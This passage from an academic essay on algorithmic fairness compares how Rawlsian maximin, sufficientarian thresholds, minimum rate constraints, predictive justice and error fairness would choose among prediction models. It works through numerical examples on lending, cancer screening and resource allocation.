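Both alternatives select Model 2, because Model 3 gives C everything it could have but gives B less than a third of what B could have. They avoid sacrificing everyone else for a group whose outcomes are hard to predict, but they treat that difficulty as fixed. If C is hard to predict because the designer collected features that suit A and B, C has a complaint that neither measure takes into account.

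### What Rawls's principle applies to

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* calls the highest possible worst-group accuracy "Rawls's max-min criterion". Rawls's own principle differs in what it applies to, which principles take priority over it, and whom it counts as worst off.

Rawls's difference principle governs a society's basic institutions, such as its economic system, and judges them by the lifetime prospects they give people. One bank's lending model is not a basic institution, so the principle does not cover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* describes the principle as one of reciprocity among people who contribute to economic cooperation, and adds that it is not adequate for deciding on the care of people with serious disabilities. It therefore does not cover a hospital's model for allocating that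 care.

Rawls gives equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle. If a court jails someone because of a wrong prediction, that person loses liberty, and Rawls would not allow the court to justify this by economic gains for the least advantaged. Reducing the highest group error on COMPAS may therefore be worthwhile, but for reasons other than the difference principle. Rigobon explicitly assumes that both prior requirements are already met, while acknowledging that systemic inequalities suggest otherwise.

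The most important difference is that Rawls identifies the worst off by their social position, whereas a minimax objective identifies them by the model's errors. If group A were the poorest people in a society and group C the richest, moving from Model 2 to Model 3 would raise the poorest group's loss by 0.15 to lower the richest group's by 0.04. In one of Diana and colleagues' tests, the groups were the four seasons, and the algorithm worked just as well. Minimax training is a general method for improving a model's weakest results, and it serves Rawls's purpose only if the group with the highest loss is also socially disadvantaged.

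Buijsman's approach is more faithful to Rawls in this respect. Buijsman starts with the most vulnerable group and asks which fairness measure has the greatest effect on that group's position. For example, equal approval rates for loans can leave members of a poorer group with more loans they cannot afford, more defaults and worse finances in the long run, even though equal rates may seem to help them. Buijsman sees this as a reason to choose another measure, such as equal false positive rates.

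Even if every designer identified the worst off correctly, models that are each fair might not together produce a fair society. Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that satisfying the difference principle in each decision does not guarantee satisfying it overall. Suppose a lender and an employer each choose between two models, and each group's benefits from the two choices add up.

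| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lender, equal model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lender, unequal model | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Employer, equal model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Employer, unequal model | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Under maximin, both organisations choose the equal model, which gives each group a total of 1.0. Each group would have had 1.3 if both organisations had chosen the unequal model, so protecting the worst off in each decision made every group worse off overall.

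The example works because a different group is worst off in each decision. If the same group were worst off under every available model, choosing the best model for that group in each decision would also give it the highest possible total. That group would still be worst off overall, so the choices would also satisfy maximin overall. Franke's argument is therefore weakest where disadvantage is most concentrated, as when lenders, employers and insurers all serve the same people badly. It is stronger where the worst-served group varies between models, but the designer of a single model usually cannot tell which situation applies.

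A published response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might do more to reduce inequality. Rawls could agree about where to act, since his principle is meant to govern institutions such as taxes and transfers. The principle could also apply to a model that a government used to set every household's taxes and benefits, but the model's designers would then have to measure people's prospects in life, which prediction errors do not measure.

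## Sufficientarian objectives: getting everyone above a threshold

Maximin gives the worst-off group priority even when that group is doing very well. Sufficientarians think the priority should stop once people have enough. On their view, whether Model 1 treats group C unjustly depends on whether a benefit of 0.40 is enough, not on what A and B have.

### Enough rather than equal

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in 1987, as an alternative to economic equality. He argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would be "of no moral consequence" whether some had more. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, calls this the doctrine of sufficiency.

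In Frankfurt's best-known case, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) use the case in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* to show why equality is sometimes an unattractive goal for a decision-making system.

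The case is a strong objection to equal shares but weak support for sufficientarianism. *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* points out that the case has a threshold of utility built in, because the fifth unit makes the difference between life and death. A utilitarian or a prioritarian would therefore also save the eight. Knight makes the same point about people who need 100 pills to be free of severe pain, since any credible theory will treat the hundredth pill as important. To be an alternative to those theories, sufficientarianism has to hold that a threshold matters in its own right, even when crossing it adds no more well-being than any other step.

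Paula Casal's "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) separates two claims. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above some threshold, which most sufficientarians take to mean that lifting people to the threshold has priority. The negative thesis denies that equality or priority matters once everyone has enough. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but not replace them.

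Casal's main objection to the negative thesis is that it overlooks serious unfairness. The thesis implies that once everyone has enough, it doesn't matter if some people have far more because of the family they were born into, or because of discrimination by race or religion. Under this view, a bank that served every applicant adequately could still give applicants of one religion much better terms.

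Liam Shields replies in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012) that sufficientarians need only claim that our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough. *Why not More Equality?* calls this position agnostic about inequality above the threshold rather than indifferent to it. Timmer (2021) notes that writers usually define sufficientarianism by two of three theses: the positive thesis, the negative thesis and Shields's claim that our reasons shift. The reply works, but someone who accepts it needs a further principle to choose between models that give everyone enough.

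Casal and others have raised a different objection to the positive thesis. If the goal is for as many people as possible to have enough, a tiny benefit that lifts one person over the threshold is worth more than a huge benefit to someone who remains far below it. Knight answers that sufficientarians should also want to bring people as close to enough as possible. How well this answer works depends on the formula for closeness.

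Computer scientists also use "sufficiency" for an unrelated statistical criterion, discussed earlier for insurance premiums, that a given prediction should imply the same outcome probabilities in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) writes it as P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S), where Y is the outcome, S the prediction and A the group. A model can satisfy this criterion even if it serves everyone very badly.

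### Four formulas

Let t be the threshold and bᵢ the benefit to person or group i. There are at least four ways to turn the view into an objective or a constraint:

- Group floor: require E[U | G = g] ≥ t for every group g.
- Headcount: maximise Σ 1{bᵢ ≥ t}, the number who have enough.
- Total shortfall: minimise Σ max(0, t − bᵢ).
- Shortfall raised to a power: minimise Σ max(0, t − bᵢ)^α, with α above 1.

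Baumann and colleagues use the group floor as their sufficientarian criterion. The other three closely resemble the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke poverty measures from economics, which average ((t − bᵢ)/t)^α over the population and count everyone at or above the line as 0. With α = 0, the result is the share of people below the line. With α = 1, it is the average relative shortfall across the whole population, and with a higher α, large shortfalls count more than proportionately.

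With a threshold of 0.8, the four models compare as follows.

| | Groups with enough | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.060 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.082 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

No model meets a floor of 0.8 in every group. The headcount selects Model 1, which leaves group C further below the floor than any other model. Model 2 would serve C better, but C would stay below the floor and B would drop below it, so the number of groups that meet the floor would fall by one. Total shortfall and squared shortfall both select Model 2. If the exponent α is above about 3.2, the largest shortfall dominates and the objective selects Model 3.

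Counting the people below the threshold is sometimes better than measuring their shortfalls. In Frankfurt's case, equal shares leave ten people one unit short, and saving eight leaves two people five units short. The total shortfall is 10 units either way, but the sum of squared shortfalls is 10 for equal shares and 50 for saving the eight, so a planner who minimised the sum of squares would let everyone die. Minimising the headcount correctly favours saving the eight. Hertweck and colleagues give the similar example of a pill that cures a patient only if the patient takes all of it.

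The shortfall formulas go wrong here because they are applied to units of medicine, and four units help a person no more than none. They suit benefits where getting closer to the threshold helps even if a person doesn't reach it. A designer therefore has to know what a benefit does for people before choosing between a headcount and a shortfall.

Hertweck and colleagues also point out that the group floor tests a group's average benefit, which does not show how many members reach the threshold. Suppose that 95 of a group's 100 members have a benefit of 0.79 and the other five have 1. The average is just over the 0.80 threshold, so the group passes, although 95 per cent of its members fall short. A group where 95 members have 0.81 and five have nothing averages 0.77 and fails. Hertweck and colleagues prefer to measure the share of people above the threshold, and suggest that a designer could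 require a minimum share, such as 90 per cent, in every group.

### Training on a headcount or a shortfall

A learning algorithm that improves a model in small steps needs information about which small changes help, and a headcount usually provides none. If a change raises C's benefit from 0.40 to 0.41, the number of groups above 0.8 is still two. The gradient, which measures how fast the objective changes as the model changes, is zero except where a group crosses the threshold, and there the objective jumps. The error rate has the same problem, so designers train classifiers on smoother losses.

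A designer can smooth a headcount too, by replacing the jump with an S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−(b − t)/0.05)). This makes training possible, but the curve is steepest at the threshold, so training will focus mostly on groups near it. Starting from Model 2, a small gain to B, at 0.75, would raise the smoothed count about 24 times as much as the same gain to C, at 0.56. A gain to A, which already has enough, would count as much as a gain to B.

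Total shortfall gives every group below the line a weight of 1 and every group above it a weight of 0, so in Model 2 gains to B and C count equally and gains to A do not count. With squared shortfall, the weight is 2(t − b), which is 0.10 for B and 0.48 for C, so C has nearly five times as much influence on the next step.

Raising each shortfall to a power α above 1 makes the objective prioritarian below the threshold t, because −(t − b)^α is an increasing and strictly concave function of b there. Knight reports that two prominent sufficientarians, Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby, favour prioritarianism below the threshold. Minimising total shortfall, without the power, is instead utilitarian below the threshold. If the threshold is a perfect score of 1, each shortfall is a loss, and minimising total shortfall is the same as ordinary training.

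Unlike prioritarian objectives, these give no weight to gains above the threshold. Suppose another model gave A and B 0.80 each and C 0.41. Its total shortfall would be 0.39, compared with 0.40 for Model 1, so it would rank higher, even though A and B together lose 0.25 for C to gain 0.01. Kuppler and colleagues state the general objection that the smallest gain below the threshold outweighs the largest gain above it.

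Knight calls this kind of priority excessive and suggests that sufficientarians should give enough a large but limited weight. One way to write this is to maximise

Σ bᵢ − λ · Σ max(0, t − bᵢ)

so that a gain below the line counts 1 + λ times as much as a gain above it. Model 2 then beats Model 1 when λ is above about 0.82, but λ would have to exceed 24 to justify taking 0.25 from A and B for C's gain of 0.01. This is a much more plausible objective. Its drawback, as Knight acknowledges, is that it needs more specification than prioritarianism does. The designer has to defend a threshold as well as a degree of priority.

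### What the rankings assume

Economists have worked out which assumptions lead to which of these rankings. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, begin with a rule that grades each person 1 if they have enough and 0 if they don't. They prove that such a rule must work by means of thresholds if it meets three conditions (and if it is possible for everyone to pass and for everyone to fail):

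- Isotony: having more never lowers anyone's grade.
- Separability: a person's grade does not depend on what other people have.
- Symmetry: the same standard applies to everyone.

The rule may use several thresholds when benefits have several dimensions. For example, a hospital might decide that a diagnostic model serves a group well enough if it finds 90 per cent of cases and half of its alarms are correct, or if it finds 80 per cent of cases and 70 per cent of its alarms are correct.

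Grades alone do not determine how to rank two distributions when some people lack enough in both. Basili and colleagues characterise several rankings, none of which depends on which person gets which outcome. The table gives the most distinctive condition behind three of these rankings and the model each selects at a threshold of 0.8.

| Ranking | Distinctive condition | Selects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough | If one more person has enough and no other grade changes, the distribution is better | Model 1 |
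| Average gap | Adding the same gaps to both distributions does not change their ranking | Model 2 |
| Largest gap, then the next largest | If only two people's gaps differ, and these include the largest, it is no worse for them to be closer together | Model 3 |

A prioritarian would reject the condition behind the average gap, which is that adding the same amount to one person's gap in two distributions doesn't change their ranking. Suppose two people have gaps of 1 and 1 in one distribution, and 2 and 0 in another. A prioritarian prefers the first. Adding 5 to the second person's gap in both gives 1 and 6, and 2 and 5. The sum of squared gaps is now lower for 2 and 5, because the second person is so much worse off that a unit of their gap matters more than a unit of the first person's.

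These results apply to attributes with a finite number of levels, where gaps are measured in steps, so a designer would have to round benefits to, say, whole percentage points. Basili and colleagues describe the average-gap ranking as embodying a utilitarian principle and the largest-gap ranking an egalitarian one. People who agree that everyone should have enough, and on how much is enough, can still disagree about all the cases where someone falls short, and they will tend to disagree along the same lines as utilitarians, prioritarians and defenders of maximin.

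### Minimum rate constraints

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the best-developed proposal for training with floors, as an alternative to parity constraints that achieve equality by making some groups worse off. A minimum rate constraint requires a statistic, such as the approval rate or recall (the true positive rate), to reach a set level in every group. The designer then looks for the most accurate model that meets the constraint.

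Setting a floor on each group's benefit is the same as capping group losses, as Diana and colleagues' second algorithm does. A floor of up to 0.40 leads to Model 1, and no model meets a floor above 0.60.

Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated their method on the standard dataset of US adults' incomes. They added a separate offset for each group to a trained classifier's scores, which changes the share of that group that gets a favourable prediction. They tried many combinations of offsets and discarded every classifier that was both less accurate and less fair than another. The remaining classifiers show how much accuracy is lost at each degree of fairness.

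Their first case concerns the rate of favourable predictions. When they measured fairness by the gap between men and women, the rate for men, the advantaged group, fell steadily as the classifiers became fairer. When they measured it by the lower of the two rates, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. High minimum rates greatly reduced accuracy, because more than 75 per cent of the people in the dataset have the unfavourable label. A classifier that gave everyone a favourable prediction would be less than 25 per cent accurate.

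The second case concerns the true negative rate, the share of people with the unfavourable label whom the classifier identifies correctly. Minimising the gap again tended to lower the rate for the group with the higher rate. Raising the minimum improved the rate for the other group until the two were nearly equal, and the gap stayed close to zero after that. The results for recall were similar, but so few people have the favourable label that there were fewer than ten classifiers to compare.

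Mittelstadt and colleagues also compared three ways of helping women in the first case. Suppose that a classifier gives favourable predictions to 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, and that the most accurate way to reach parity is a rate of 20 per cent for both. A floor of 30 per cent would also produce parity, but without changing the rate for men. A floor of 20 per cent would raise the rate for women as much as ordinary parity does, but leave men at 30 per cent. In the experiment, only ordinary parity made the classifier less accurate for men, and the lower floor gave the highest overall accuracy of the three.

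The experiments illustrate the method well, but much of the result follows from giving each group its own offset. Changing the women's offset has no effect on men, and the designer has no reason to change the men's offset until the floor exceeds the men's rate. If the law forbids treating groups differently, or if one model has to serve everyone, a floor can still make some groups worse off. In the example, raising the floor from 0.56 to 0.60 replaces Model 2 with Model 3, which is worse for groups A and B.

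The results also come from the training data, which Mittelstadt and colleagues used because test data would add noise and make the pattern harder to see. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a designer who promises a floor has to meet it for new people. In Delaney and colleagues' test of minimax training, the worst-off group did noticeably worse on new data than on the training data. A designer would therefore need to train for a target somewhat above the floor, especially for small groups.

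### Where to put the threshold

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of principle. Minimizing total shortfall selects Model 3 for thresholds between 0.56 and 0.66, Model 2 for thresholds between 0.66 and 0.88, and Model 1 for anything higher. At 0.5 or below, Models 2, 3 and 4 all have a shortfall of zero. Someone who held the negative thesis and cared about nothing else would then be indifferent between Model 2 and Model 4, although Model 2 is better for every group. A minimum rate constraint avoids this because the objective is then to maximize accuracy among the models that pass.

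Knight lists several accounts that philosophers have proposed of what counts as enough: contentment, the point at which compassion is no longer called for, a life with dignity, and freedom from duress. All of these concern how a person's life is going, and none translates directly into a threshold on a model metric, such as a recall of 0.8. A refused loan may push one applicant below any of these thresholds but barely inconvenience another.

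The consequences of a prediction sometimes suggest where to set the threshold. Suppose that, compared with no screening, a cancer patient gains 10 if a screening model catches the disease and loses 5 if it wrongly reassures them. If the model's recall is r, the patient's expected gain is 10r − 5(1 − r), which is positive only if r is above one third. A hospital that used a model with lower recall for some group would leave that group's cancer patients worse off, on average, than if it had not screened them. This is a good reason for a floor of one third, but utilitarians and prioritarians would accept it too.

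Where no such reason is available, people could choose the threshold together. Basili and colleagues show that under some voting rules nobody can gain by misreporting their opinion, provided that everyone prefers thresholds closer to the one they favour. Simple majority rule is one of these if the number of voters is odd. For example, if five people favour floors of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, majority voting selects the middle value, 0.60. The person who favours 0.80 cannot raise the result by asking for 1. But whether the vote is fair depends on who the voters are. If most of them belonged to groups A and B, they might well choose a floor that left C where it was.

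The less confident a designer is about the threshold, the stronger the case for a formula whose penalty doesn't jump there. If the threshold is 0.80, a headcount counts a score of 0.79 as a full failure, while squared shortfall gives it a penalty of only 0.0001.

### When no model reaches it

None of the four models brings everyone up to the threshold of 0.8. A designer could lower the threshold until some model meets it, which is equivalent to maximin and selects Model 3 at 0.60. The designer could instead minimise the shortfall from 0.8, which selects Model 2, or use none of the models.

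Sufficientarianism allows a designer to reject every available model. Hertweck and colleagues distinguish theories whose demands can be checked against a single distribution, such as sufficientarianism, from theories that require a comparison with the alternatives, such as maximin and utilitarianism. Given four bad models, a maximin designer has to call one of them the best, but a sufficientarian can say that all four are unacceptable and that the bank or hospital should collect better data, look for better features or leave the decision to people. People's decisions may also fall below the threshold, so the designer would need to measure them before rejecting a model in their favour.

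Basili and colleagues sensibly suggest that one can use a threshold to judge whether a distribution is acceptable and almost any other principle to decide how to improve one that is not. For a predictive model, this would mean training on another objective, such as a prioritarian one, and using the threshold as an evaluation metric to decide whether anyone may use the model. The algorithm would then never have to train on a headcount.

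### Enough of what?

A floor on accuracy may do little for the people in a group. If only 20 per cent of them would repay a loan, a bank can reach an accuracy of 0.8 by refusing everyone. A floor on approval rates would prevent this, but the bank could meet it by making loans that people cannot afford. Buijsman sees the same problem in equal approval rates.

Recall seems more closely tied to what people need, at least in medicine, but a hospital can reach a recall of 1 in every group by flagging every patient. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer and the hospital can scan 1,000. One model flags 1,000 patients, and scanning them finds 70 cancers. Another flags 4,000, including 90 with cancer, and so meets a recall floor of 0.9. If the hospital scans a random quarter of those 4,000, it will find 22 or 23 cancers on average. If it scans the patients with the highest scores, it may find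 70 again, but then the extra flags will have made no difference.

Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that raising recall for a disadvantaged group produces more false alarms, and that hospitals would have to provide the resources to follow them up. The hospital in the example could set its floor on the share of cancers in each group that doctors find in time to treat. That floor is much closer to what patients need, but meeting it would depend on the number of scanners as well as on the model.

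## Whether prediction loss measures how well off people are

A loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth, whereas principles of distributive justice concern how well off people are. An objective that applies such a principle to losses therefore assumes that a bad prediction harms the person it is about, and that the people with the worst predictions have the strongest claims. But a better prediction may not make that person better off. For example, raising a model's recall helps cancer patients only if a hospital can act on the cases the model flags.

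Researchers disagree about whether prediction loss measures how well off people are. Some apply principles of justice directly to a model's performance. Others require only that predictions be accurate and free of systematic error, and apply the principles later, to the rule for deciding who gets what.

### The case for judging predictions

Sometimes people benefit directly from an accurate prediction. Rosenfeld and Xu give content recommendation, medical diagnosis and career planning as examples. If a model that tells people whether a mole is cancerous is wrong more often for those with dark skin, it serves them worse, and there is no later allocation step that could make up for it.

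Designers can often avoid unequal performance. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) explains that a model that is too simple may fit a minority badly if the minority's data differ a lot from the majority's. Adding more minority examples to the training data can sometimes improve predictions for the minority without making the majority's worse. The paper adds that where EU discrimination law applies, unequal predictive performance could itself be discrimination.

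The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that predictive models have to meet moral norms of their own, which they call predictive justice. Their research group, MINT Lab, writes in its announcement *'On the Site of Predictive Justice' published in Nous* that they think unequal performance can be a reason to criticise a model whatever its downstream effects. Lazar's conference handout, *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), states the principle that a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline in its performance for advantaged ones.

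The argument starts from the empirical claim that cameras, censuses and medical research tend to treat advantaged people as the norm and so work worse for everyone else. This disparity results from injustice and helps sustain it. Designers therefore have reason both to repair past wrongs and to avoid contributing to new ones.

If group C in the table of four models is disadvantaged and groups A and B are not, the principle probably rules out Model 1, since Model 2 would raise C's benefit by 0.16 while lowering the combined benefit of A and B by 0.25. It probably permits Model 2, since raising C's benefit by another 0.04 would lower the combined benefit of A and B by seven times as much. Both judgments are uncertain because the principle sets no threshold for a disproportionate decline.

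Lazar and Stone also consider why a model performs worse for a group. They think that an innocent statistical cause makes the injustice less serious and that a cause rooted in past injustice makes it worse. As an example of a statistical cause, suppose that everyone in one group has either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and everyone in another has either a 40 or a 60 per cent chance. A bank that knew these chances exactly and predicted the more likely outcome for each person would still be wrong about 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second.

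The handout gives three reasons for keeping predictive justice separate from the justice of decisions. First, people often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, which is circular if they judged the prediction by the decisions it would lead to. Second, mixing the two makes it easier to skew predictions for political ends. Third, engineers who built their own idea of a just society into a model might bypass the democratic process. The handout suggests testing a model over a range of reasonable decision thresholds. Testing a bank's model at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, would leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it.

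The handout acknowledges that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more than the justice of predictions. *Evidence Without Injustice (2025)* raises a further doubt by comparing two algorithms that seem morally different, although both track crime patterns and both spread their harms unevenly across groups in an unjust society. It argues that no prevailing theory, including predictive justice, can fully explain the difference.

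### Prediction and allocation as separate tasks

In *From fair predictions to just decisions*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) distinguish the fairness of a prediction algorithm from the justice of the rule that allocates a good. In their account, an institution first chooses a principle of justice and something measurable that stands for it, such as need or desert. If the institution cannot observe that quantity in time, it uses a prediction. It then ranks the candidates by the observed or predicted value and gives the good to those at the top.

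In one of their examples, a university department predicts researchers' future h-index, a measure of how often others cite their work. The department could use the predictions to allocate job interviews by desert, inviting the 10 per cent with the highest predictions, or to allocate a career support programme by need, picking the 10 per cent with the lowest. The prediction errors are the same in both cases, but the people who benefit under one rule miss out under the other.

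Kuppler and colleagues match each principle with an allocation rule in the earlier example of an employment agency with limited places on a support programme. The last column of the table adds what the agency would need to know to apply each rule.

| Principle | Who gets a place | What the agency needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | Whoever must get one for all job seekers to end up equally served | What each person has already received |
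| Desert | Those who have contributed most to public welfare, or members of historically marginalised groups | Past contributions, or group membership |
| Sufficientarianism | Those whose social and economic resources are below a threshold | Current resources |
| Prioritarianism | Those in the greatest hardship or most excluded from society | Degree of hardship or exclusion |
| Equality of opportunity | Equally eligible people have the same real chance of one | What makes people eligible |

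The agency predicts who will still be unemployed in six months, but these rules use that prediction only if the agency treats it as a measure of hardship or eligibility. The agency could observe much of the other information the rules need without predicting it. Distinguishing the two tasks is useful, but prediction still involves moral choices, because somebody has to choose what to predict.

Kuppler and colleagues' strongest argument is that the agency has to identify an injustice before it can correct it. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men register with the agency, which has 100 places, and that because of discrimination by employers, 60 of the women and 40 of the men will stay unemployed without help. An accurate model identifies all 100. A model that has to predict unemployment equally often for both sexes would flag 50 women and 50 men, so at least ten women who need a place would miss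 out and at least ten men who don't need one would get it.

This argument assumes that the agency wants to help. An agency that gave places to the people most likely to find work could use the same accurate prediction to exclude women. Kuppler and colleagues acknowledge relying on a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker". A designer who doubts the agency's intentions has a reason to build protection into the model, although an agency with bad intentions could probably exclude people some other way.

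### Error fairness

Kuppler and colleagues do apply one principle of justice to predictions, which is strict equality in the distribution of errors. They think people may need or deserve different amounts of help, but see no reason why anyone should need or deserve a higher chance of error. They disagree with Lazar and Stone partly over whether a model should perform equally well for everyone or whether its performance for disadvantaged groups should take priority.

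*From fair predictions to just decisions* calls its version error fairness. Let ε be the difference between the predicted and the true value, V a person's observed features and U their unobserved ones. A model is error-fair if

ε ⊥ (V, U)

which means that ε is statistically independent of all these features, so that knowing everything about a person would tell us nothing about the error to expect.

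The paper proposes testing a model by collecting its errors on new data and fitting a regression that predicts them from the observed features. The R² of this regression, the share of the variation in errors that the features explain, should be close to zero. The paper acknowledges that a low R² is not sufficient, because errors may depend on unrecorded features.

The test can also miss differences in the size of errors. If a model's errors are +0.1 or −0.1 equally often for men, and +0.4 or −0.4 equally often for women, the average error is zero for both, so a regression of the errors on sex has an R² of zero. Regressing the absolute errors on sex would reveal the difference, as would mutual information, another measure the paper suggests, which detects any kind of statistical dependence.

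Full independence is too demanding when outcomes are uncertain. In the loan example, a bank that predicts everyone's exact chance of repaying makes errors of 0.1 or 0.9 in the first group and 0.4 or 0.6 in the second. Unless the bank finds better information about the second group, it can make the errors alike only by predicting less accurately for the first. The paper presents error fairness as an aspiration. A more achievable version would require the average error to be zero in every part of the population that the designer can identify.

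Even a model with no errors can predict the wrong thing. The paper describes a hospital that wants to treat patients according to medical need and measures need by their past spending on treatment. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the wealthier one spent $8,000 and the poorer one $3,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly has a loss of zero for each patient, so an egalitarian, a prioritarian and a defender of maximin who looked only at losses would find nothing unfair. But the hospital would treat the wealthier patient first. Reweighting the losses would not help, because both are already zero. The designer has to have the model predict a better measure of illness.

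### Accurate predictions and harmful treatment

The cancer-drug case from Baumann and colleagues, mentioned earlier under statistical parity, shows how accurate predictions of the right target can still lead to harm. They measure burdens in disability-adjusted life years, where −1 is the loss of a year in full health. No treatment has a value of −0.4, treatment without side effects 0, and treatment with side effects −0.8, so treatment does no harm on balance only if a patient's chance of avoiding side effects, p, is at least 0.5.

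Suppose that every patient has a p of either 0.7 or 0.3, and the hospital knows which. The higher chance applies to 30 per cent of minority patients and 70 per cent of majority patients. A patient can expect −0.24 from treatment if p = 0.7 and −0.56 if p = 0.3. The table compares treating only patients who can expect to gain with three ways of equalising treatment rates.

| Rule | Minority treated | Majority treated | Average for minority | Average for majority |
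|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if p is at least 0.5 | 30% | 70% | −0.352 | −0.288 |
| Treat 70% of each group | 70% | 70% | −0.416 | −0.288 |
| Treat 50% of each group | 50% | 50% | −0.384 | −0.320 |
| Treat 30% of each group | 30% | 30% | −0.352 | −0.352 |

None of the equal rates makes the minority better off. At 70 per cent, minority patients do worse on average than the −0.400 they would get if the hospital treated none of them. The hospital uses the same predictions in every row, so the prediction loss is also the same and cannot help to choose between the rows.

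Baumann and colleagues recommend applying maximin to patients' expected burdens instead. This rules out treating 70 or 50 per cent of each group. Maximin ranks the remaining two rules equally, because the minority scores −0.352 under both, but leximin breaks the tie in favour of treating everyone who can expect to gain.

Better predictions could help the minority only by changing who gets treated. Suppose a new test divides the 70 per cent of minority patients with p = 0.3 into two parts, one with p = 0.7 (20 per cent of the minority) and one with p = 0.14 (50 per cent). The hospital would then treat half of the minority, and its average would rise to −0.320. If the test instead divided the same patients equally between p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, their average squared loss would fall from 0.21 to 0.20, but nobody's treatment would change.

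### Starting positions

The cancer patients all start with the same burden, but most people affected by a model do not start equally well off. Prioritarians and sufficientarians care how people's lives go, but a loss reflects at most what the model adds to those lives or takes from them.

Suppose a wealthy person starts with a well-being of 0.8 and a poor person with 0.2, and a perfect prediction would add 0.1 to either. Each person's final well-being is then their starting level + 0.1 × (1 − their loss).

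| | Loss, wealthy | Loss, poor | Well-being, wealthy | Well-being, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Model L | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Measured by loss, the wealthy person is the worst-off under Model K. Minimising the largest loss therefore selects Model L, which transfers well-being from the poor person to the wealthy one. Maximin applied to well-being selects Model K.

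The other principles have the same problem. The gap in losses is smaller under Model L, but the gap in well-being is smaller under Model K. If benefit is one minus loss, the sum of log benefits is higher under Model L, but the sum of log well-being is higher under Model K. A sufficientarian who minimises the shortfall from a benefit of 0.7 chooses Model L, but one who minimises the shortfall from a well-being of 0.5 chooses Model K. Only a utilitarian, who maximises the sum, chooses the same model either way, because adding an amount to each person's total that is the same under both models cannot change which model has the larger sum.

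A designer who knows people's starting positions can correct the loss. If person i starts at sᵢ, and a perfect prediction would add vᵢ, their final well-being is sᵢ + vᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ). On a prioritarian view, a small reduction in their loss should then have a weight of

vᵢ · w(sᵢ + vᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ))

where w is the weight of a small gain in well-being at that level. With logarithms, a reduction in the poor person's loss under Model K counts three times as much as the same reduction in the wealthy person's.

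These weights depend much more on how well people's lives are going than on their prediction losses. Going from the worst possible prediction to a perfect one lowers the poor person's weight relative to v from 5 to 3.3, and the wealthy person's from 1.25 to 1.11. If a perfect prediction added only 0.01, the weights would hardly change. For a model with small effects, a prioritarian objective is therefore close to an ordinary weighted average of losses, with weights that the designer can set in advance. Raising losses to a high power makes sense only if a bad prediction can by itself make someone badly off, as when a court jails the wrong person.

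Predictive justice partly avoids the problem because it gives priority to people whom society disadvantages, regardless of who has the highest loss. It could therefore favour Model K if the poor person belonged to a disadvantaged group and the wealthy person did not.

A bank or an employment agency is arguably not responsible for everything in people's lives. *From fair predictions to just decisions* treats such cases as problems of local justice, in which one organisation allocates one kind of good. If ten organisations each compensated the same person in full for the same disadvantage, they would overcompensate. But an organisation that ignores starting positions can favour the people who need its help least. A reasonable compromise is to count only starting positions in the area the organisation deals with. An employment agency, for example, can consider people's chances of finding work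 without its help.

### Dividing goods among people who start unequal

In *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) study this problem for goods that cannot be split. They judge an allocation by each person's initial utility plus the value of what that person receives. One of their motivating cases is ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of calls each week. It prioritises mothers who are less engaged with the programme and aims for equal engagement between demographic groups after the calls.

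One of their examples has four identical items and two people. The poorer person starts at 1 and gains 3 from each item, while the richer one starts at 10 and gains 10 from each. The table shows the result of applying the principles discussed so far to the two people's final positions.

| Items to poorer and richer person | Final positions | Selected by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 1 and 50 | Utilitarian sum |
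| 1 and 3 | 4 and 40 | None of these |
| 2 and 2 | 7 and 30 | Sum of logarithms |
| 3 and 1 | 10 and 20 | Leximin |
| 4 and 0 | 13 and 10 | Smallest gap |

All the principles in the table use the same facts about the two people, so even perfect predictions would not settle which allocation to choose.

Boehmer and Kreisel instead use a standard based on envy. An allocation fails if anyone would prefer another person's starting position and items, minus one item, to their own. No way of handing out all four items meets this standard. For example, if the poorer person gets three items and the richer person gets one, the richer person has 20 but would value the poorer person's starting position and items, minus one item, at 1 + 2 × 10 = 21.

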